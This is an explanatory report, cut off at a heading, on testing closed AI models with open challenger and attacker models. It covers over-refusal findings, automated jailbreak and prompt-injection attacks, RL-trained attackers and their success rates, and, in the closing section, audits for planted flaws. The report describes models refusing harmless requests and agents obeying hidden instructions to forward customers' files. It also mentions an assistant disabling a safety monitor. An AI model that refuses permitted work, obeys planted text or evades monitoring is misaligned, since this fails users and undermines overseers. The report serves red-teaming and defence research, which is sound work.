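Comparison works best when a question has one right answer. It works badly for summaries, because two good summaries can emphasise different things. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, the disagreement measure alone scored 0.53 on a summarising task, barely better than guessing.

Comparing answers is also a natural way to find regressions, the faults an update introduces. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe engineers at Google running the same input through two versions of a program. A chatbot's operator can likewise save the old version's answers and compare them with the new ones. An unchanged open model then provides a third answer. If that answer matches the old one but not the new one, the update may have made the chatbot worse.

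Even a change in how a provider runs a model can affect its behavior. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) applies differential testing to copies of one model that run at different numerical precisions. It looks for inputs that jailbreak the model at one precision but not at another.

The best evidence on needless refusals and slanted answers comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving honest business advice. Twelve closed models answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores.

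Three judge models then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules. At least one of the five broke the rules, or came close enough to be doubtful, on 24% of a random sample of requests and on 82% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. Some of this rise is unsurprising, since five very different answers are unlikely to all be acceptable. But the share of requests on which all five failed also rose, from 1.1% to 5.1%.

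Some of the cases were clear failures. Claude Opus 4 refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology. Several large models refused to write ordinary code because the programming language Rust labels the feature "unsafe", while smaller models treated the request as harmless. A small challenger can evidently expose a needless refusal by a larger model, but a challenger that answers almost anything will also flag many correct refusals. When a voter asked which US presidential candidate to support, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden, unlike most of the other models.

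With only one challenger, no majority can show which model is unusual. A second challenger may help: in Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, the largest improvement usually came from going from one extra model to two. Someone still has to decide what the rules require. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted OpenAI's rules differently.

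### Errors that comparison misses

Comparing models' answers misses the errors they share, which can be refusals as well as false facts. All the OpenAI models in Zhang and colleagues' study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers thought this broke OpenAI's rule about presenting any point of view on request. Comparing those models with one another would not have revealed this possible error.

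Reviewers can look for shared errors by reading some of the answers on which the models agree, but this is slow. In the 1,000-question example, 100 randomly chosen agreements would contain only three or four errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find the agreements most likely to be wrong, using the models' internal activations. Among the 10% of claims it ranked most likely to be false, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. Activations from the better model were enough, and accuracy fell slightly with only the weaker model's activations. An organisation could therefore try this with its open challenger alone, though it would need labelled examples to train the classifier. On unfamiliar datasets, the classifier's detection score fell from 0.82 to about 0.65.

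Ordinary questions also rarely trigger failures that depend on a hostile input, such as an email with a hidden instruction to forward the customer's files. An attacker has to write that email, but a checker can help detect the failure by reading the same email. The failure is easy to see if the checker answers the customer's question while the production model starts forwarding files, but comparing the two won't reveal it if both obey the hidden instruction.

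## Experiments that pair many attackers with many targets

An organisation choosing an open model as an attacker wants to know how capable that model must be to find failures in a stronger closed model. Testing one attacker against one target can't show this, because a low success rate could mean that the attacker is weak or that the target is well defended. Two large studies help separate these explanations by running many attackers against many targets.

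### More than 600 pairs

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open-weight attackers against 29 targets, including seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals to attack would not distort the comparison. This changed the attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to engineering, by at most four percentage points. It also made some attackers up to 18 points worse at following precise instructions, and the researchers counted malformed attacks as failures.

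Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. HarmBench's classifier, which took no part in the attacks, scored every reply afterwards. Where an attacker used several attack methods on the same target, the researchers kept the best result. Access to the closed models cost about $2,000 in total, or roughly $13 per attacker-target pair, so an organisation could afford to try several attackers on its own production model before choosing one.

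More capable models were better attackers. Their exam scores ranged from 15% to 62%, and average attack success rose roughly linearly with the score. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was above 0.84.

More capable models were also harder targets. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's exam score rose to 62%, the score of the strongest attacker, Qwen2.5-72B. Above 62%, the success rate fell quickly.

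Social science scores on the exam best predicted an attacker's success, while science and mathematics scores predicted it less well. Panfilov and colleagues count psychology, health and philosophy as social science. They suggest that attacking a model draws on the same understanding of people as persuasion does. But a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion, and all the correlations were high because capable models do better in almost every subject. A good psychology score might help in choosing between two otherwise equal attackers, though a trial against the real target would be more informative.

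The researchers repeated part of the experiment on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic harms, using only the PAIR method. The attackers succeeded more often on these requests than on HarmBench's, and stronger models again did better. But with one method and fewer pairs, the rank correlation was only 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the same pairs on HarmBench, so exam scores are a rough guide to which of two attackers will do better.

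### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues also predict success from the capability gap, which is the difference between the attacker's and target's exam scores after each is converted to a logit. The logit of a score *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near its ends. A 10-point gain raises the logit by 0.54 when the score goes from 20% to 30%, but by 2.50 when it goes from 89% to 99%. This reflects the idea that the last few points on an exam are the hardest to gain.

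If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, then

gap = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line between this gap and the logit of the success rate. They give the median line, leaving out four unusual targets, as

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. Two equally capable models have a gap of zero, and the formula predicts that the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 62% against a target that scores 80% has a gap of 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90, and the prediction drops to about 9%.

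The minus sign before 0.79 is probably a misprint. Panfilov and colleagues list the lines for individual targets, and the constant is positive for 19 of the 23 that follow the general trend, including all five closed models on the list. They also write that an attacker remains highly effective until the target overtakes it, which is hard to reconcile with the 31% success rate that the minus sign gives for equal models. With a plus sign, the formula gives a success rate of 69% for equal models and 32% when the attacker is at 62% and the target at 80%. The lines for the five closed models give between 32% and 62% in the second case.

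The sign does not affect the slope, so success falls as the gap widens either way. But an organisation that relied on the printed formula could reject a challenger that would have succeeded on a third or more of its test requests.

The curve also fits some targets much better than others. The gap explains about 80% of the variation in success rates for the larger Qwen2.5 models, but only 29% to 47% for four closed reasoning models (o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which are the targets most like a current production model.

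The best definition of the gap is also uncertain. The logarithm of the ratio between the two exam scores fitted the data slightly better than logits did. Panfilov and colleagues preferred logits because they expect them to work better for future models that score near the exam's maximum. The two definitions give similar predictions for weak models and increasingly different ones for strong models, where the experiment had the least data.

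### Attack methods and judges

Besides PAIR and TAP, the attackers used the published methods Crescendo, which attacks over the course of a conversation, and PAP, which writes 25 separate attempts without learning from the replies. TAP did best overall and PAP worst.

This differs from the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which a 7-billion-parameter model did worse with PAIR than with the same number of independent attempts. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers had up to 72 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of feedback. The studies also used different instructions for the independent attempts, so attacker size may not fully explain the difference in results.

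The ranking of methods changed on the best-defended targets, where PAP and Crescendo often did better than PAIR and TAP. An organisation that chose its method by average success could therefore discard the one that works best on its own production model. To save money, the researchers attacked the closed models only with PAIR and, for the strongest attackers, TAP, so the results may understate what the same open models could have achieved with all four methods.

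In most of the experiment, each attacker also scored its own attempts. To test whether a better judge would help, the researchers ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and changed only the model that supplied the scores. More capable judges agreed more closely with HarmBench's classifier. A better judge raised the success rate when the attacker could submit only the attempt the judge ranked highest, but the choice of judge made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted.

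A better judge therefore picked out good attacks more accurately, but its feedback did not help the attacker write them. A standing challenger could use a cheap judge during the attack and save the expensive one for the final verdict, where mistakes produce false reports. Both attackers in this test were small, though, and a stronger one might learn more from good feedback.

### Targets that break the trend

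Four early Llama models (Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2) were much harder to attack than their exam scores suggested. According to the fitted lines, Qwen2.5-72B would succeed on about 99% of requests against Qwen2.5-7B but only 10% to 15% against the Llama 2 models, even though they scored lower on the exam than Qwen2.5-7B. These figures are approximate because the lines fit the Llama 2 models poorly.

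Panfilov and colleagues think safety training is the reason. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained against adversarial inputs. Every target also ran with safety instructions written for Llama 2, which may have suited the Llama 2 models best. Later Llama models followed the general trend again.

These exceptions show that a weak model can resist a much stronger attacker, at least if its developer accepts some needless refusals. They also mean that a customer can't use a closed model's exam score to judge how well defended it is. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred to measure defence by the amount of computing spent on safety training, but developers rarely disclose that figure.

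The researchers acknowledge other limits. Four methods cannot cover everything a person might try, and people carry a discovery from one request to the next. This weakens their forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective, because the forecast treats a person as a fixed attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. Training a model to attack could also make it far more effective than expected from its exam score, and this has since happened with some small open attackers. The experiment tested models with instructions but without the filters, tools and monitoring of a production system.

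### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement with newer attackers. The attackers were two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, and two closed ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so an attacker can plan where the target can't see. Each attacker received one set of instructions and then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, without further help.

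The researchers prepared 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime and weapons. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, and a request counted as a success only if a reply scored 5, meaning it gave detailed guidance a layperson could follow. The table shows results for the four attackers and seven of the targets. Each attacker's figure is the share of requests on which it succeeded against at least one target, and each target's figure is the share on which at least one attacker succeeded against it.

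| Model | Role | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | Attacker | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini (closed) | Attacker | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | Attacker | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B (open) | Attacker | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | Target | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | Target | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B (open) | Target | 71% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | Target | 61% |
| o4-mini (closed) | Target | 34% |
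| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | Target | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (closed) | Target | 3% |

The best attacker was an open model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use one. The other open model, Qwen3, was the worst by a long way. It often told the target its plans, and sometimes abandoned the attacker role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A short trial would have revealed both problems.

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded for at least one of the 36 pairs. Even if every pair had only an independent 10% chance of success on each request, the 36 pairs together would succeed on about 98% of them. The results in the table imply that at least half of the pairs succeeded on no more than 34% of requests, because a pair can't do better than the combined result for its attacker or its target.

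Hagendorff and colleagues scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores closely matched the judges', with a reliability of 0.925, where 1 is perfect. But the judges agreed only moderately with one another on exact scores. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, so they sometimes graded their own replies.

The targets rarely gave harmful replies when the researchers sent them the 70 requests directly, so the conversations caused most of the failures. Adding a fixed safety reminder to every message that reached the targets greatly reduced the failures. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked again with the reminder in place, using ten of the requests, only five of its 900 messages drew a top-scoring reply. An operator could add a reminder like this without changing the model, though the researchers did not measure how often it would make a target refuse harmless requests.

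### Where the two studies seem to clash

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were better attackers, but Qwen3 235B was probably the most capable of Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers and did worst. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Qwen3 235B scores 145.8 and the other three attackers score between 140.4 and 142.2, though Epoch may have tested different versions from the ones in the study.

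One exception among four attackers doesn't overturn a trend across 22. Panfilov and colleagues also gave their attackers much more support, with software that managed the revisions and scores and, for some models, extra training to keep them attacking instead of answering the harmful request themselves. In the other study, nothing corrected an attacker that lost track of its role. General ability may predict success well only when software keeps the attacker on task.

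The studies also seem to differ on whether an attacker needs to reason. Hagendorff and colleagues gave their instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and only four of 900 replies reached the top score. They concluded that advanced reasoning was essential. Yet Panfilov and colleagues' attackers were ordinary chat models, and many succeeded often. Reasoning seems to matter most when the attacker must plan a whole conversation alone. But reasoning isn't enough, since attacks by Qwen3, a reasoning model, received lower average harm scores than DeepSeek-V3's.

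The results for Llama 3.1 70B are harder to explain. It followed the general trend in Panfilov and colleagues' experiment, where the fitted line gives Qwen2.5-72B a success rate of about 85% against it. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, four attackers together succeeded on only 33% of requests. That study used different requests, required more detailed harmful help to count a success, and allowed one conversation per attacker instead of 25 attempts. Such choices affect success rates so much that the two figures don't show the model was safer in one study than in the other.

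Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each new generation of models becomes better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. Panfilov and colleagues' curve likewise predicts that a production model kept in service unchanged will become easier to break as open attackers improve. It also predicts that a more capable replacement will be harder to break, which may be why o4-mini resisted more requests than the older GPT-4o.

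### Pairs from the same family

Neither study establishes whether attackers do better against targets from their own model family or developer. Panfilov and colleagues had about 120 pairs from the same family, such as one Qwen2.5 model attacking another, but did not compare them with pairs from different families. Hagendorff and colleagues had only four pairs from the same developer, one for each attacker, and reported success rates for attackers and targets, not for individual pairs.

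A simple average would be misleading. The Qwen2.5 family included both the strongest attacker and several of the easiest targets, so its members would score well against one another even if their shared origin made no difference. A fair test has to allow for each model's general strength, for example by fitting

logit(success) = *A* + *T* + *s*

Here *A* is the attacker's general strength, *T* is the target's general weakness, and *s* is an extra amount added only for pairs from the same family. A clearly positive *s* would mean that models attack members of their own family better than their other results predict, and a negative one would mean that attacks work better between families. Panfilov and colleagues published results for individual pairs, so someone could do much of this calculation without a new experiment.

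Even then, the answer would concern only how often attacks succeed, not whether an attacker from another family finds failures that a relative misses.

### A challenger that is never replaced

The best open models are several months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports an average lag since January of four months, or 8 points on the capability index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points.

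How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill tested and on whether developers could have seen the questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months in September for a test of visual reasoning with photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, estimates 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that any single figure hides differences between skills. None of these estimates measures skill at attacking models.

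They also describe the best open models, which an organisation may not have the hardware to run. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, scores about 9 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. A challenger of 7 or 8 billion parameters would usually be further behind.

The gap keeps growing if an organisation doesn't replace its challenger. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, about 5 points below OpenAI's o3, which came out a month earlier. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 159.4, so an organisation still using that version of R1 would have been 17 points behind. Switching to Kimi K2.6, an open model that was released the same week as GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 151.6, would have cut the gap to about 8 points.

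Epoch's points can't be converted directly into the exam scores that Panfilov and colleagues used, but the Panfilov curve gives an idea of how a growing gap affects success rates. The table gives the predicted rates, with up to 25 attempts per request, for a challenger that stays at 80% on the exam while each new version of the production model scores higher.

| Production model's exam score | Success with the formula as printed | Success with +0.79 |
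|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 69% |
| 85% | 20% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 35% |
| 95% | 3% | 13% |

According to the curve, there would be no decline if the organisation replaced the challenger often enough to keep the gap constant. The challenger can be somewhat less capable than the production model and still find failures. More attempts or specialised training could also slow the decline for an old challenger.

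Despite the falling success rate, the production model in the example may have become no safer against the attackers the organisation worries about, because they can download each new open model as it appears. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

Replacing the attacker gives up the advantage of a fixed one, so an organisation may want to keep the old attacker for comparison and add a new one to search for failures. Running both against the same version of the production system for a while lets it see how much of any jump in the failure count comes from the new attacker.

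## Trained open attackers tested on commercial models

Most of the attackers in those experiments had not been trained to attack. Other researchers have trained small open models specifically to attack and tested them on commercial models, which is the closest anyone has come to testing an open challenger against a closed target.

### A small attacker against leading models of 2025

The research lab Transluce published the best-known of these studies in September 2025. In *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents*, Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B, an open model then more than a year old, to jailbreak open and closed models. They gave it 48 prohibited tasks involving weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. Two judges scored the targets' replies, and experts spot-checked them.

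| Target | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% |
| GPT-5-main | 78% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 28% |

All three targets are 2025 models that their developers have since replaced, so these rates don't apply to current products.

The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is striking because in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, four reasoning models, all far more capable than Llama-3.1 8B, together succeeded on only 3% of requests against it. The two studies used different requests and scoring, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Hagendorff and colleagues gave their attackers instructions but no training, and a model that resists such attackers may still be vulnerable to a trained one.

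These look like real failures, because the tasks were clearly prohibited and an attacker that succeeds on 92% of single attempts isn't relying on rare replies. But some of the answers were inaccurate, so they might not have helped a layperson who followed them. On the two best-defended systems, outer filters also blocked many of the attacks. Those attacks still matter to a developer, because they show that only the filter stops a harmful reply. An operator whose users always go through the filter would have fewer failures to fix.

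### Newer targets for jailbreaks

The Transluce researchers trained their attacker on all 48 tasks, so their results don't show how it would do on tasks it had never practised. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, tested this with 47 of the tasks, a newer attacker (Qwen3.5-9B) and two newer targets, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both targets are open-weight. The attackers trained on eight tasks and then attempted the other 39.

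The researchers compared three ways of training the attacker. The first was ordinary reinforcement learning against the target. The other two made up for the lack of early successes by using a weakened copy of the target that had learned to stop refusing.

One of these, the propensity bound, comes from earlier work at Transluce. The weakened copy writes a harmful reply *y* to the attacker's input, and the reward includes a correction for how much less likely the real target was to write it:

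log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)

*p* is the real target's probability of writing the reply, and *q* is the weakened copy's. If the real target is 1,000 times less likely than the copy to write it, the correction is −6.9. If a better input makes the target only 100 times less likely, the correction is −4.6. The correction therefore shows the attacker's progress before its first success.

The third method, introduced by Burzyński and colleagues, restores the target's defences in steps. The weakened copy has parameters *W* + Δ, where *W* is the original set and Δ is the change that removed the refusals. The attacker trains against *W* + *α*Δ, with *α* falling from 1 to 0 in five steps, and moves to the next step when its average score is high enough. In a separate test on one task with only two steps, all three training runs failed at the last step.

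The table gives single-attempt success on the 39 unpractised tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Defences restored in steps | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

So a small attacker can learn from a few tasks and succeed on others of the same general kind. The ranking changed when the researchers trained a separate attacker for each of the hardest tasks, chosen because thousands of earlier attempts had failed. Restoring the defences in steps then did best in all 12 comparisons, with success rates from below 1% to 61%, while the propensity bound almost never worked. A mix of easy and hard tasks may have helped the attackers in the table, because success on the easy ones gave them something to learn from.

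These rates depend on a model judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the targets. When Burzyński and colleagues had five other models grade a sample of the replies, different judges agreed on 78% to 90% of the pass-or-fail verdicts. The other judges also tended to score gpt-oss-120b's replies lower than it did. The researchers thought human experts would probably have to settle whether the technical content was correct.

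The two methods that use a weakened copy need the target's parameters, so they can't train an attacker directly against a closed model. The newest results for jailbreaks of closed models come from prompted attackers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tests Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using open Qwen models of 27 and 32 billion parameters with their refusals removed as attackers. They made 15,652 attempts on each target, half with TAP and half with PAP. These results are from a version of the paper that uses five judges instead of the original three, and an attempt counted as a success if at least four of the five judges voted that it was.

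The attack success rates were 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. The newest model did worst, but it also faced a newer attacker. Fable 5's rate was low partly because it returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts. Among the TAP attempts that got any reply, the rates were much closer, at 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1% respectively.

The judges again made a big difference, confirming between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes the attack software had reported, depending on the target and method. The study left out a production system's filters and monitoring, which would lower the attack success rates. A trained attacker might raise them, as the two results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest.

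### Agents that read hostile text

Open attackers trained for prompt injection have been tested on much newer closed models. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, the training method that He and colleagues later used for comparison. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that RL-Hammer had success rates of 98% on GPT-4o, 72% on GPT-5 and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, RL-Hammer failed completely against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, which Yin and colleagues could break only after training their attacker on easier targets.

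The choice of first target greatly affected the results. Training that started with GPT-4o-mini and moved on to GPT-5.6 Luna produced an attacker that broke 1.4% of Luna's test cases in ten attempts. Starting with GPT-5-nano instead raised that to 87.5%.

The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After further training on Luna, 1.9% of its attempts succeeded, which was enough for reinforcement learning to make progress. Training on Terra itself then raised the success rate to 29.2% on the same cases.

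The test cases came from AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an agent handles shopping, software projects and everyday errands while reading material that an outsider could have altered. The attacker trained only on the software cases. The table shows the final attacker's results on all 560 cases against eight targets. It had trained against only the first two targets.

| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts |
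|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |

The failures were concentrated in certain cases. The attacker succeeded in 18.3% of its attempts against Terra, so if every case had been equally easy, it would have broken about 87% of them within ten attempts. It broke 45%. In the cases it broke, about four in ten attempts worked. Letting Terra reason for longer hardly reduced the share of cases broken within ten attempts, which was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 43.6% at the highest.

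These failures are easier to judge than jailbreaks because the agent either carried out the planted instruction or did not. The software gave the attacker the user's request and the location where the planted text would appear, but a stranger who alters a public web page usually doesn't know what a visitor's agent is doing there. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who can guess the request, for example on a page that people visit for only one purpose, and probably overstate the risk elsewhere. The agents also ran in the benchmark's test environment, without whatever protection the companies add to their own products.

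### Attackers trained to draw out false statements

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B to look for factual errors as well as compliance with harmful requests in another copy of Llama-3.1 8B.

They began by turning ordinary conversations around. The target answered a large number of everyday prompts, and the attacker learned to guess the prompt from the answer. The researchers then gave it answers they wanted the target to produce, had it write several prompts for each, and trained it to prefer the prompts that made the answer most likely. To keep it from settling on one trick, they trained a series of attackers with the reward

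log *p*(*y* | *x*) − *λ* log *a*(*x* | *y*)

The first term is high when prompt *x* makes the target likely to give answer *y*. In the second term, *a* is the probability that the earlier attackers, averaged together, would have written *x*, and *λ* sets the penalty for repeating them. The first attacker in the series succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests, counting the best of 25 prompts for each request. The whole series also reached 98%, but with far more varied prompts.

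To elicit false statements, the researchers took wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular myths. One model wrote a reply that would support the wrong answer, and a second wrote a prompt to draw out that reply. With 25 attempts per question, they got the target to support the wrong answer in 85% of 3,600 cases. An attacker trained only to guess prompts from answers succeeded in 82%, so the later training added little. For harmful requests, the same training raised success from 42% to 98%.

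The 85% probably includes some replies that aren't real errors. In one published example, a user claims to have been bitten by a vampire and the model describes the transformation, which most readers would call joining in a story. Li and colleagues also had to supply each false statement in advance, so this kind of attacker can test whether a model repeats a known myth but cannot discover an error that nobody has listed. A checker can discover unlisted errors, at least when it doesn't share them. The researchers did not try the false-statement attacks on any closed model.

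They used the same approach to draw out aberrant behaviour described in a psychiatric manual, which is closer to auditing a model for misbehaviour in ordinary use.

### Transfer from open targets to closed ones

If attacks transfer from an open model to a closed one, an organisation can avoid most of the closed model's fees by training the attacker on an open target it runs itself and using the closed model only for the final test.

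When the Transluce researchers trained their attacker only against gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, it succeeded on 89% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on a few per cent or less against the strongest targets. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trained an attacker against an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. That attacker averaged 81.5% success in a single attempt across 12 models, six of them closed, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The previous best method averaged about 37%.

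Li and colleagues had much less success with transfer. Using the best of 25 prompts, their attacker succeeded on every request against the Llama model it had trained on and on 98% against Llama-3.3 70B, but on only 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, the rate was 28% when the prompt replaced the operator's instructions and 16% when it was sent as a user message, and only the 16% figure applies to ordinary chatbot users.

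Some of that transfer may have come from jailbreaks that users had invented, since the attacker was first trained on real chatbot conversations, which could include them. When the researchers replaced these with computer-generated conversations, the success rate stayed at 100% on the original target but fell to 88% on the larger Llama, 8% on GPT-4o through the user's message, and zero on Claude. An organisation that builds its own attacker should perhaps start from real conversations, but it would then be partly rediscovering attacks already in circulation.

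An attack can also transfer as fixed text. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) collected attacks that had worked on one open model and replayed them unchanged on others, including closed models, where they often worked again. Even when attacks found on one model worked on a second, attacks found on the second did not necessarily work as well on the first. Attacks found on larger open models seemed more likely to work on other models.

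The results from closed agents are similar. After Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Terra, it also did better against Luna, the easier model, breaking 93.8% of cases in ten attempts instead of 87.5%. Training on a weak model can be enough for attacking a poorly defended production model, as the results for Llama-3.2-1B show, but a well-defended one needs an attacker trained on a harder target.

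High transfer doesn't prove that models from different companies share the same flaws. They may well share some, since the same attacker broke both gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. But the attacker writes a new input for each task, and may have learned a general skill that works on any model with modest defences. A shared developer is also a poor predictor of transfer. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker only on OpenAI models, yet it succeeded in 95% of cases against DeepSeek's model and 7% against OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

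Either explanation supports using a challenger as an attacker. But it also suggests that an operator may gain less safety than hoped from having a second company's model approve a chatbot's replies, because an attack that gets past one model could get past the other. If a transferred attacker finds nothing, that is weak evidence of safety, since its training target may simply have been too easy.

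### How a weak model becomes a strong attacker

The capability-gap curve, in which success falls as the target becomes more capable than the attacker, comes from attackers that had not been trained by reinforcement learning to attack. That may explain why these results seem to contradict the curve, which would predict that an 8-billion-parameter model had little chance against Claude Sonnet 4.

Yin and colleagues tested the same 4-billion-parameter model before and after training, which separates the effect of training from that of general ability. Before training, all of its attempts against GPT-6 Luna failed. Afterwards, 21.4% succeeded, even though GPT-6 Luna was not used in the training. The model had become much better at this one narrow task, but it was still weaker than its target in mathematics, law and the other subjects the exams measure. Li and colleagues found that even a model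 with 1 billion parameters could learn to jailbreak Llama-3.1 8B.

Stronger targets were still harder to break. GPT-5-thinking failed far less often than GPT-5-main, and within the GPT-5.6 family the attacker's ten-attempt success rate was 93.8% on Luna, 45.0% on Terra and 7.3% on Sol.

Sol is probably less safe than its result suggests, because the attacker had never trained on it. The attacker broke 16.7% of the software cases on Sol within ten attempts. The same rate for Terra rose from 6.1% to 58.3% as the attacker trained on Terra. Yin and colleagues thought a similar rise could happen with Sol, but they couldn't afford to test this.

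Small attackers therefore suit an organisation that knows which failures it is looking for and can score them automatically, but they are less likely to suit an open-ended search. The 39 unpractised tasks in Burzyński and colleagues' experiment closely resembled the eight practised ones, and NVIDIA's attacker improved much less on goals that differed from its training. Padmakumar and colleagues report that successful attacks from NVIDIA's best trained versions were also slightly less varied on average than those from the original Qwen3-8B.

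### What a campaign costs

Training a small attacker is now cheap. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $50 per run for a single task and about $200 per run for several. An organisation should budget for more than one run, because some runs in the study never found a working attack on the hard tasks, while others with the same settings did.

The closed model's fees can be much larger. In the study of Claude models, the researchers let PAIR try up to 12 revisions in each of eight parallel conversations, so a single request could require 96 replies from the target. All 7,826 requests could require about 750,000 replies. The researchers ran out of credit and abandoned this part of the test for Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

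Fees per success also rise as the target gets safer. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success. In Yin and colleagues' test, the average was 1.4 attempts for DeepSeek-V4-flash and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also costs considerably more per query than Terra. If an attempt against Sol cost 20 cents, each success would cost about $7, not including the cost of checking that it was real and not a duplicate.

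An organisation can save money by doing most of the training on open targets and then running a small trial against the production model. Yin and colleagues' trial against Terra took 1,800 attempts, or $360 at the same assumed price. If a few attempts work, it may be worth paying for further training on the production model. If none do, the money is better spent on a harder training target. The organisation can also start from an attacker it already has. Yin and colleagues gave theirs extra training on Muse Spark 1.2 without repeating the earlier stages, and its ten-attempt success rate rose from 35.5% to 82.3%.

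## Audits for hidden or unprompted misbehaviour

An auditor, which can be a model or a person, looks for misbehaviour without knowing what is wrong with the target, or whether anything is. A red team looking for jailbreaks, by contrast, already knows what it wants the target to do. An audit can look for behaviour that the developer may never think to test for, such as an assistant favouring one government in policy discussions, or disabling a safety monitor instead of repairing it.

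Auditing a production model doesn't reveal how many problems the auditor missed, because there is no complete list to check against. Researchers therefore train models to misbehave in specific ways, without telling the auditor what they are. If the auditor identifies the planted flaw in 4 of 16 audits, the detection rate is 25%. Researchers can also test the auditor on models without a planted flaw to measure how often it falsely reports one.

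### How researchers plant a flaw

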